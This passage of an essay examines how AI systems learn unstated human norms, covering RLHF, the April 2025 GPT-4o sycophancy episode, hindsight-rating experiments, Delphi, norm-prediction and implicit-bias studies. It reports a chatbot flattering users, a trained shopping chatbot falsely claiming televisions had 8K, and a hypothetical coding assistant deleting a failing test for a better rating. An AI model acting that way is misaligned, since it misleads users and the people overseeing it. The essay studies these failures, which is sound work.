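Köster and colleagues' explanation is that enforcing any rule takes much the same skills (noticing the mark, chasing the offender and aiming), while obeying has to be learned separately for each berry. A second taboo meant more offenders early on, so the agents had more practice at punishing, and reliable punishment then taught everyone to avoid the poison sooner. If this is right, groups that punished more early in training should have spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was clear among the 15 groups with one taboo (−0.79),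 but weaker and not significant among the 15 with two (−0.39).

The researchers chose the taboos themselves and rewarded the agents for enforcing them, so the experiment shows how agents learn to uphold existing rules. Leibo and colleagues, who include several of the same people, have since criticised this kind of model because its results depend on reward values the modeller has to pick, and small changes in the order of those values can change the outcome dramatically. I would therefore not conclude much about human societies from the finding, but it does illustrate a limit of sanctions as evidence. Agents received the same punishment for eating the harmless berry as for eating the poisonous one. A machine that observed only the punishments would correctly learn that both were forbidden, but not which taboo the group could safely drop.

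### A chatbot that pleased its users

RLHF went visibly wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

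OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for thumbs ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy has 90% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Only the weights differ between the two cases, so the flattering reply can win even if both signals are accurate.

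These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account is less definite. Its early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably contributed, but the company did not isolate its effect.

OpenAI's tests before the release also failed to identify the sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Such user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. They share the weakness of the new training signal, because users who enjoy flattery will reward it in a trial too.

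In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The owner of the business plan can judge immediately whether a reply is encouraging, but she won't find out whether it was good advice until she tries to get a loan.

### Ratings before and after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot gives better advice if people rate it after seeing the consequences. They argue that someone who rates a conversation straight away is rating a prediction of how things will turn out, and that the chatbot can influence this prediction.

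Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1 to her, and buying one without it is worth −1. One set has a 10% chance of having 8K, but the chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90%. Just after the conversation, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but its true expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the chatbot learns from her immediate rating, it is rewarded for exaggerating.

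Now suppose that a separate simulation, with no access to the conversation, determines whether the set has 8K, and she gives her rating after hearing the result. Exaggerating no longer helps the chatbot, because it cannot change the simulation's result. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate. If it wrongly puts the chance at 20%, the expected value is −0.6 instead of −0.8, but the chatbot cannot make this error worse by lying.

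The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger language model simulated the customers, including their decisions and ratings. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers steadily more satisfied while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customers rated the chatbots after a simulated outcome instead, satisfaction and true value rose together.

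They then tested two finished shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
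|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating at the end | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying because the immediate ratings were nearly equal. A company that relied on them could not have known which chatbot was misleading its customers, and might have released the worse one.

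Some of the benefit may extend beyond shopping. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and training with simulated outcomes lowered it to 0.667. Both changes are in the expected direction but small.

The participants afterwards learned only a fact about a television. The researchers had set their requirement, and it stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows that people judge advice better when they know more, but not what happens when an outcome changes what they care about. The family whose funeral film leaked, for example, might decide in September that privacy matters more to them than they had thought. A simulation could show them a leak in March, but only if somebody had thought to include one.

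People who decided not to buy learned nothing new before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked someone out of a television that was just what she needed, she would never have known, and the chatbot would have kept its good rating.

Rating decisions in hindsight also brings back the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. The bias hardly matters when the question is whether a television has 8K, but it could matter a great deal in medicine, because a system that learned from such ratings might become as cautious as the surgeon who fears blame. Averaging over many simulated patients would remove the effect of luck, but not the raters' tendency to punish a death more than they reward an extra five years of life. Liang and colleagues accept that their method will need to adapt to longer and more complicated chains of consequences. In those cases, showing raters the whole range of simulated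 outcomes might be better than showing them one.

### Asking for a fact or a verdict

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that asking people whether something breaks a rule gives different answers from asking them only for the relevant facts and having a machine apply the rule. Developers may prefer to ask for facts because judgements are often expensive to collect. For example, if a block of flats bans aggressive dogs, a developer could ask people which dogs in a set of photographs look aggressive and count those as violations, instead of asking which dogs break the rule.

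The study used four sets of images or texts, each with its own rule. One set was about dogs. One group of participants said whether each dog was large, badly groomed or aggressive, without knowing about any rule. Another group read the rule and said whether each dog broke it. According to MIT News' *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, the factual answers implied significantly more violations in every set than people found when they judged by the rule. The average difference ranged from 8% for a dress code to 20% for the dogs. Models trained on the factual answers also found too many violations, and they did worst on the cases that people disagreed about.

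The researchers did not test why people are more lenient when they judge. The University of Toronto reports that a large difference remained when the researchers gave the first group more context, so a lack of context does not fully explain it. I suspect the consequences matter. Somebody may have to give up a pet if a dog is judged to break the rule, but not if it is only described as aggressive, so people who judge may look harder for a reason to let the dog stay.

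Any system that treats a norm as a list of features could recognise every feature and apply the stated rule correctly, yet still be harsher than the people who wrote the rule. MIT News notes that a model of this kind that estimated the risk of reoffending could lead to higher bail or longer sentences. Balagopalan and colleagues sensibly conclude that a system meant to reproduce verdicts should learn from verdicts.

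The lenient verdicts may still be wrong. A neighbour with a small child might say that the rule means what it says and that the participants were too soft to enforce it. The labels don't show whether the participants were lenient out of good judgement or because they dislike confrontation. The same kind of question arises with the crisps, which could reflect a preference or a weakness.

### Acts that nobody judges

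The library's record contains rebukes only for what the librarian saw. Suppose some visitors also cut maps out of old atlases in the basement, and the staff discover the damage years later and have nobody to rebuke. A system that learned from the rebukes would learn that people object to curry, but not that they object to stealing maps, which nearly everyone would think was worse.

The problem is more serious if the learner also acts. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test may get a better rating than one that reports the failure, if the user doesn't check. Liang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that RLHF can teach a system to deceive when the people giving feedback cannot fully observe what it does. More ratings would not help, because the unobserved act would still get the higher score.

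Silence is hard to interpret even when people are watching. Vinitsky and colleagues count it as approval, but they partly correct for how rare punishment is by giving the punished and unpunished cases the same total weight in training. The prediction then depends on whether an act is punished more often than average. Suppose drivers honk at 10% of those who cut in and at 1% of drivers in general. A well-trained classifier would put the probability of disapproval for cutting in at about 92%, even though most drivers who cut in went unpunished.

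This correction fails when people have a reason to keep quiet about one kind of case. If the head of the library eats curry at the reading tables, the staff may say nothing because they think she is entitled to, or because she decides on their holidays. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls informal rules about how to enforce norms "metanorms" and notes that they vary substantially across societies. Whether silence means indifference or good manners may therefore depend on the town. A machine would have to learn when people in a place speak up before it could learn much from their silence.

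People who give feedback may disagree with each other. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer a formal reply and 40 prefer a blunt one. The RLHF formula gives the formal reply a reward 0.41 higher, just as it would if all 100 people had the same slight preference for formality and made many random errors. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards formality for everyone, including the 40 who actually prefer bluntness. A reward model could avoid this if it had information about who was asking, but it would still need a rule for cases where one reply has to serve everybody. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality can't capture every preference of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

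Finally, a system that waits for blame learns only after the harm is done. This is acceptable when the harm is as minor as the smell of curry in a library, but not when the system publishes a patient's medical records, because the patient's anger will not make them private again. The system could try to predict blame from reactions to similar acts, or ask first, as the second family did with the priest before filming. Asking first prevents some harm, but the priest has to answer before he knows how the filming will turn out, so his answer is no better informed than the first ratings of the shopping chatbots.

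## What language models learn about unstated norms from text

A system can learn what people blame each other for without being blamed itself, because people have written a great deal about it. A large language model learns from this writing before anyone uses it, since it is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. That text includes complaints, gossip, advice and excuses as well as descriptions of what people did.

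Suppose a man answers his phone during a school play. A camera would record only a man holding a phone. Online, the woman who sat behind him might complain angrily, others might take her side, and he might admit that he shouldn't have answered but explain that his father was in surgery. His post conveys the norm, his breach of it and a possible exception, and the replies to it show whether other people accept the exception. To predict such replies well, a model has to learn which acts people object to and which excuses they accept.

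The surgery may be made up, but the replies are still judgements made after the act, and a record of choices doesn't include such judgements. As with the librarian's rebukes, an observer has to assume that angry words express disapproval of the act.

### What people leave unwritten

People write mostly about what surprises or annoys them. They rarely mention, for example, that passengers on a bus didn't sit on each other's laps. A model might infer that norm from a story in which somebody breaks it, but the more consistently people follow a norm, the fewer such stories there are. People also rarely write about doing nothing. One parent may complain online about a man using his phone during a school play, while thirty others who noticed forget about it by the interval and write nothing.

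Some communities write little, or write in languages that are rare in the training data, so a model may learn about them mostly from outsiders. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) draws on ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged 15 everyday behaviours in 10 situations each. The models made societies look more alike than they are and got some of the differences between them wrong. Either a shortage of text from some places or a failure to use the existing text would explain this.

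A model that accurately predicts a community's judgements might still ignore them when it carries out a task. It might also have learned habits that the writers of its training text would reject, and this needs a separate test.

### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, an early large-scale attempt to predict moral judgements. Delphi takes a description of an act and returns a short verdict. The researchers started with a language model already trained on common-sense questions, then trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations made by paid online workers. Delphi could adjust its verdicts to small changes in wording. It judged throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. It also judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please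 a child was wrong.

Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time on situations outside its training data. GPT-3, an OpenAI model without this extra training, matched them 60.2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models need explicit moral teaching. They kept this conclusion in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5%.

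Two other results in that version suggest that the models had already learned much of this from text. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when the prompt included worked examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training examples (fewer than 2,000). That is far too few to teach a model all of everyday morality, but it may be enough to show it what sort of answer the crowdworkers gave. Delphi's advantage over GPT-4 may therefore reflect training for this particular test as well as a better grasp of people's norms.

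Delphi's 92.8% score measures agreement with crowdworkers who were mostly educated white Americans. The test situations also closely resembled the training examples, while members of the public asked stranger questions. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the website also easily obtained racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

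### Predicting what people find appropriate

Later models came much closer to people's judgements without Delphi's special training. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They had ratings from 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

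GPT-4.5's estimates of the average rating accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants' own ratings were further from the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.76 points, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87, and each was closer to the average than at least 98% of the participants. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2025, and newer models have superseded the other three.

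The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average rating while the people gave their own. Suppose three people rate whistling on a bus 2, 4 and 6. A model that answers 4.5 is closer to the average than two of the three, even though all three may know what other people think of whistling. To beat the model over 50 scenarios, someone would need to hold almost exactly average opinions across all of them.

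Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a person's estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too, as the researchers suggest. The study does show that a model can estimate a group's average judgement of familiar acts very accurately without living among its members.

All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because couples in films and novels do it so often. They all rated mumbling there as less acceptable than people did, though it may be the most considerate way to talk at the cinema. Three of the four rated reading in church far too low; the participants probably had hymns and scripture in mind. These explanations are the researchers' speculation. Some mistakes, such as GPT-4.5's low rating for waving to a friend in one's own room, disappeared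 in newer models.

When one model erred, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. So a developer who checks one model's judgement against another's will miss some mistakes that both make.

Nearly all the scenarios involve acts that people have been judging for decades, so the results do not show whether people form some verdicts only when a new kind of act occurs. To test this, researchers could ask a model whose training data ended before a new practice appeared to predict people's reactions to it, then compare the predictions with what people later said. If the predictions were accurate, people's verdicts were at least partly implicit in norms they already had.

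### Predicting what people do about a breach

A person who understands a norm also needs some idea of how others will react when somebody breaks it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, studied these reactions using 450 breaches of everyday norms drawn from Reddit posts, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. They asked 871 people what observers would do and should do. They then put the same questions to six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller models that anyone can download.

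People expected observers to do nothing in 22% of answers about family and close friends, 38% about acquaintances and colleagues, and 60% about strangers. They expected direct confrontation fairly often among close friends and family but rarely among strangers, who have less standing to interfere. The models overestimated both gossip and confrontation. At least one of the smaller models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66%.

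Harsher views of the acts cannot fully explain this, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as wrong as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them less wrong. Text may be part of the cause, since people seldom write about being annoyed and saying nothing, but have a story to tell when they confront somebody. Rai and colleagues' comparison does not test this explanation. The human answers also show what people expected observers to do rather than what observers did, and as few as three people rated each scenario.

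The answers about gossip show that people can disapprove of how their own community enforces norms. People said that observers would gossip but should not. When the researchers asked what observers should do, the models' answers also shifted away from gossip, but towards telling the offender off, whereas people preferred restraint. A mediator who relied on such a model could end up recommending a confrontation where most people would have let the matter go.

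The three larger models were their companies' latest when the researchers ran the test, but all three now have successors, which may do better.

### Acting on unstated values

A model that can estimate how people would judge an act may still not use that estimate when it does a task. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 tasks to 100 American crowdworkers and six models. Each model did every task 100 times. The tasks included working out a restaurant bill, choosing a flight and dividing students into study groups. None of the instructions mentioned a value, but each task could be done in a way that reflected one, such as protecting privacy or the environment.

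The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since superseded all six. In 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models' choices differed significantly from people's. For example, 76% of people bought a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market rather than for $45 at a chain store. Claude always chose the farmers' market, while the other five models chose it at most 5% of the time. When dividing students into two groups, people and GPT-4o mostly mixed strong and weak students, while the other models usually put the strong students together.

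Some of these differences are less serious than they sound. All six models always paid $2.50 extra for a battery from a shop that didn't sell customers' data, while 70% of people did. The difference is significant, but the models made the same choice as most people. A hundred runs of one model don't reflect the range of values that a hundred people do. Arunasalam and colleagues accept that models shouldn't aim to match the human proportions anyway. If 60% of people prefer the greener product, an assistant should find out whether its own user is one of them. Only GPT-4o and Gemini asked users any questions, and they did so only occasionally, about the tip or about which shares to buy.

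The fruit basket result is harder to excuse, because five of the models usually chose the chain store, which only a minority of people chose. But the people were not spending their own money, and they may have guessed that the study was about ethics. If some of them would have chosen the chain store in everyday life, the models' choices were closer to how people behave than the figures indicate, and further from how people like to think they would behave.

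Some of these choices probably did not express values, either. Changing the order of the options in multiple-choice tasks substantially changed what all six models chose, although no order made them resemble people. Position also influenced the shoppers who picked the stockings on the far right, but their choices don't show that they valued that position.

Tipping gives the best hint of a gap between what models can predict and what they do. People added 19.1% to the bill on average, while GPT-3.5 added 9.0% and GPT-4o added 13.1%. Telling the models that the restaurant was in the United States raised their tips only slightly. Placing it in Japan lowered them slightly, though many Japanese people consider any tip rude. Travel guides often describe both customs, so a lack of text is an unlikely cause. But the researchers did not ask the models what the local custom was, so it is unclear whether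 a model had failed to learn the norm or had learned it but did not use it when calculating the tip.

### Associations that people would disown

A language model can learn people's biases from the words they put together. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, favoured the group they were writing as and disparaged others. Only some of the models with further training, such as training on human feedback, did so. This training therefore seems to remove some of the bias, at least from a model's direct statements.

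Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, looked for biases that ordinary tests miss. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, all now superseded. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on ordinary tests. On questions that could be answered only by guessing from a stereotype, it correctly responded that it had too little information 98% of the time.

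The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test for language models. They gave each model a list of words and told it to write one of two labels after each. GPT-4, for example, had to write "girl" or "boy" after seven arts and humanities subjects and seven sciences. The score is calculated as follows:

bias = share of "girl" labels on arts subjects + share of "boy" labels on sciences − 1

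A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means every label follows the stereotype, and −1 means every label goes against it. In one run, five of GPT-4's seven "girl" labels went to arts subjects and five of its seven "boy" labels went to sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In a test of race, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

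An obvious weakness of this test is that the instructions make the model choose a label for every word, and the stereotype may be the only thing that connects the word to a label. A sociologist who studies prejudice could complete the list the same way because she knows which associations are common. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a similar dispute about the human test. Many psychologists now think that test detects regularities in people's surroundings more than private attitudes.

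Bai and colleagues' second test is therefore more important. They had each model write short profiles of two people and then decide who should do what. Given Julia and Ben, a workshop on weddings and one on management, GPT-4 tended to assign Ben the management workshop, even though it overwhelmingly rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people. It also tended to recommend a white candidate for an executive job and a black candidate for a secretarial one. The decisions were less biased than the word lists, and the models sometimes refused to decide. According to an earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), the word test predicted these decisions better than older measures based on a model's internal representations of words.

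The manager with the hiring record would disown choices like these. Choosing Ben once to run the management workshop does not prove bias, because somebody has to run it. The evidence is the pattern across thousands of decisions, which a user who asks one question never sees. But the test makes the model choose between two brief profiles, so it does not show how large the bias would be if the model had full CVs and could recommend both candidates.

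Newer models still have such associations. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with transgender people, in both English and Spanish. Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without having models write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering.

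| Models | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the bias greatly in Claude but hardly at all in Gemini or Llama. The OpenAI result is harder to interpret because it compares two different models. These models have successors, and many current models reason by default.

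Stopping to think might lead the woman with the crisps to choose fruit, but reasoning seems to help a model only where it can recognise a stereotype. Apsel and Jones also tested words that have nothing to do with social groups, such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but usually appears near words such as "damage". Reasoning did not reduce those associations. This suggests that the models' later training against prejudice explains part of the improvement on stereotypes. A habit that people disown but that nobody has trained the model to avoid might persist however much the model reasons.

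Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, argue that models can develop new biases from their own experience of making decisions, as well as from text. Cleaning up the training text would not prevent these new biases.

### Does predicting a norm amount to learning a value?

The pattern-completion theory of Leibo and colleagues suggests that language models can learn unstated norms from text. It holds that people's tastes form through experience and culture, and it doesn't assume a fixed reward function behind their choices. If this is right, inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function that doesn't exist, and a model that completes patterns as a community's members do has learned much of what they have.

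But the pattern has to guide the model's own conduct. Strimling and colleagues had their models estimate only other people's ratings. The same estimates would help an assistant avoid giving offence or help a scammer avoid suspicion. How a system uses them depends on its objective and later training, and the tipping results suggest that it may not use them.

A norm can also differ from what people value, as in the congregation whose members would privately welcome phones at funerals. If a researcher asked them how appropriate it was to film, they might all give low ratings, and a model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have learned the norm but not what the members wanted. Strimling and colleagues' defence of their comparison makes this problem worse, because they argue that ratings are people's estimates of a shared standard. If so, a model that predicts the ratings has learned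 what people believe the standard is, but not whether they would keep it if they had the choice.

Norms for people may not apply to machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. People considered the same division most appropriate whether a person or a language model made it, but overall they judged the model's divisions more harshly. Most existing text is about how people may treat each other, so a model that learned from it how much selfishness people tolerate would overestimate how much they tolerate from a machine.

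Publishing predictions about norms can also change those norms. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a purely descriptive model of the judgements that a particular group of people made. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a moral judgement is about what people ought to do, so a system that issues judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The objection is strong when a system answers the public, as Delphi did more than four million times. Someone who asks whether it is rude to skip a cousin's wedding wants to know whether to go, so they will read "it's rude" as advice even with a disclaimer beside it. A chatbot that overestimates how often people confront each other can also influence behaviour. Some users may confront a neighbour because they think it is normal, then write about it online, where later models will learn from their accounts.

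## Which values to adopt when behaviour and reflection disagree

A language model could learn to predict both what a person will do and what they will say about it afterwards. If the two conflict, the model's designers still have to decide which one it should act on.

Suppose a maths tutor gets more requests for lessons than she can accept, and she goes through them quickly on her phone. In one year she accepts 60 of 100 requests from families of her own ethnic group and 45 of 100 equally suitable requests from other families. She then buys an AI assistant to answer the requests for her, and before it starts, it shows her these figures. She is dismayed and says she doesn't want to choose her pupils like that. The Facebook users whose likes favoured their own race might have said the same if someone had shown them the pattern.

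The assistant could follow her choices, what she endorses on reflection, or a rule that everyone affected could accept. Her dismay may also be partly for show, in which case acting on it could deprive her of something she wants.

### Following her choices

Under noisy rationality with β = 1, her 60 acceptances out of 100 imply that the reward for accepting a pupil from her own group exceeds the reward for declining by ln(60 ÷ 40), or 0.41. For the other families, the difference is ln(45 ÷ 55), or −0.20. An assistant that follows her choices would conclude that a pupil from her own group is worth 0.61 more to her than an equally suitable pupil from another group.

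The main reason to accept this conclusion is that anyone who overrules the tutor needs to know better than she does what is good for her, and outsiders often don't. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of retirement saving. Workers save more when employers enrol them in a savings plan unless they opt out, but this may not leave them better off. A worker may be saving by making fewer trips to see her ageing parents, and no financial record shows how much those visits meant to her. The tutor may likewise know things about teaching that her record leaves out.

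But behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what people want, sometimes for mundane reasons. Ludwig and colleagues cite an analysis of New York City data in which 47% of people summoned to court for low-level offences failed to appear. The courts threaten such people with arrest, as if they had chosen to stay away. When researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place were easy to find, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points, which suggests that at least some people had missed court because they hadn't understood the form.

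The assistant would also exaggerate the tutor's bias, just as ranking posts by predicted clicks exaggerates users' biases. Whenever two equally suitable families wanted her last free hour, it would choose the one from her own group.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for another objection, that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. The tutor may favour familiar names because she grew up in a part of town where she met few people with other names. The families she turns down also adapt by no longer writing after a few refusals, and in next year's record they will appear to have lost interest in maths.

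According to Kim and colleagues, the premise that a machine ought to have our values, whatever they are, needs its own justification, which facts about behaviour can't provide.

A designer who follows the tutor's choices anyway should collect as many as possible, preferably ones in which she had something at stake. The model would include the families' ethnicity as a feature, because it helps predict her answers.

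### Following what she endorses

Sotala takes the example of an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The tutor is in a similar position, since she is inclined to say yes to familiar names and wishes she weren't. If the assistant serves that inclination, she will have paid for a tool that makes it harder to be the person she wants to be.

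But a desire about a desire might be just as hasty. Her wish has more authority if it survives careful thought. Such thought might lead to what John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it by comparing her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and revising either until they fit together. Suppose the tutor's principle is that equally suitable requests deserve equal chances, but she sees nothing wrong with taking her cousin's daughter first. She can decide that the cousin should wait like everyone else, or amend the principle to make an exception for family.

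Rawls was writing about moral judgement, and Ludwig and colleagues extend the idea to everyday decisions. For them, a person is at reflective equilibrium if she chooses what she would have chosen after carefully processing all the information available at the time. They define her error as the difference between her actual decision, D, and that ideal decision, D*:

error = D − D*

The tutor's acceptance rate is 15 percentage points higher for her own group, so D is 15. Someone who treats her choices as her preferences assumes that the error is zero, so D* is also 15. Someone who nudges people, for example by changing the default in a savings plan, assumes that everyone errs in the same direction. Traditional recommendation algorithms allow for errors but assume they average out to zero.

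The tutor says that D* is 0, so her error is 15 points, and an assistant that copied her behaviour would get her values wrong. Suppose a second tutor has the same record but, when she sees it, explains that she teaches in Somali, that few others in town do, and that she wants to continue. Her error is close to zero, so a nudge towards equal acceptance rates would be wrong for her, although she might prefer the assistant to go by language instead of ethnicity.

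Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to help people find their own D*. They model this on Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which a human adviser discussed retirement savings with employees. Of 315 employees offered this help, 286 wanted it. Among those who met the adviser, 28% increased their savings immediately, 56% committed to an increase at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. An algorithm could explain the options, supply predictions and point out common mistakes. For the tutor, it could put all requests in the same format, estimate how long each pupil is likely to stay, and warn her that names may be influencing her.

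Kim and colleagues cite research in which people made fewer unethical and biased decisions when they thought slowly and analytically. But they also cite studies in which irrelevant factors influenced professional ethicists' moral judgements about as much as other people's, so even extensive practice at reflection doesn't seem to make anyone immune to such factors.

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, and act on that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that how to put this into practice is far from clear. The AI's conclusions would also be difficult to check. If the assistant said that a wiser version of the tutor would give up teaching, she could not tell whether it was right.

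Ludwig and colleagues' version is easier to test because it requires only information she could have had at the time. They suggest presenting the same decision in different ways to a small random sample of users. Those at reflective equilibrium should be less likely to change their minds. The researchers call this test imperfect. For example, a bigot who has never doubted himself would pass, while someone who has thought hard about two equally good options might not.

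Stable and sincere reflection can also be a worse guide than impulse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but on impulse he lies to protect Jim, and then feels he has done wrong. An assistant that followed only Huck's considered principles would have helped him turn Jim in.

A designer who follows reflection needs to observe fewer choices and hold more conversations. As with the manager's hiring record, the assistant should show the tutor the patterns in her choices and ask about them more than once. It should also record which facts or arguments changed her answer.

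### Is reflection only more rationalisation?

The tutor explained her choices after making them, so she may have invented the explanation, as people did when they gave reasons for picking a face they hadn't picked. If people's reflections are also rationalisations, they are a poor guide to what a machine should do.

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that it is often useful for people to invent reasons for what they have done and then come to believe them. Instincts, habits and social norms influence behaviour without any reasoning, but natural selection, experience and culture have shaped them to work fairly well. By inventing a belief or desire that would have made an action rational, a person can extract information from these influences and use it in later reasoning. Cushman calls the invented reason a useful fiction because it did not cause the action but may still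 be a good reason.

His example comes from Fiji, where a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafoods. Most of these are toxic, though some are harmless related species. A mother who avoids them only because other women do might conclude that they are dangerous. This belief was not her original reason, but it is largely true, and it may stop her from giving the foods to a sick relative, which the taboo does not forbid.

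Cushman points out that this is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so when the tutor explains herself, she may be doing the same thing as a machine that watches her. Her explanation is therefore a weaker check on the machine's conclusion than it appears. She knows much more about herself than the machine does, but she can make the same mistake of seeing a sensible motive where there was only a habit.

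The inference can go wrong in the tutor's case. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that families from other groups are less reliable than her own. She notices that she has just declined one of their requests. She supposes that her instincts would make her decline 80% of the time if these families were unreliable and 40% of the time if they weren't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

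(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.33

If she notices herself declining another request the next evening, the probability rises to 50%, even though no pupil has missed a lesson. The calculation is correct, but it relies on her assumption that her instincts respond to reliability. If she would have declined just as often either way, the probability should have stayed at 20%.

Cushman claims only that rationalisation increases biological fitness on average. Favouring one's own group may have helped our ancestors to survive, but that doesn't mean the tutor would want to have this desire. Its survival benefit is also not evidence of whether a particular boy will do his homework.

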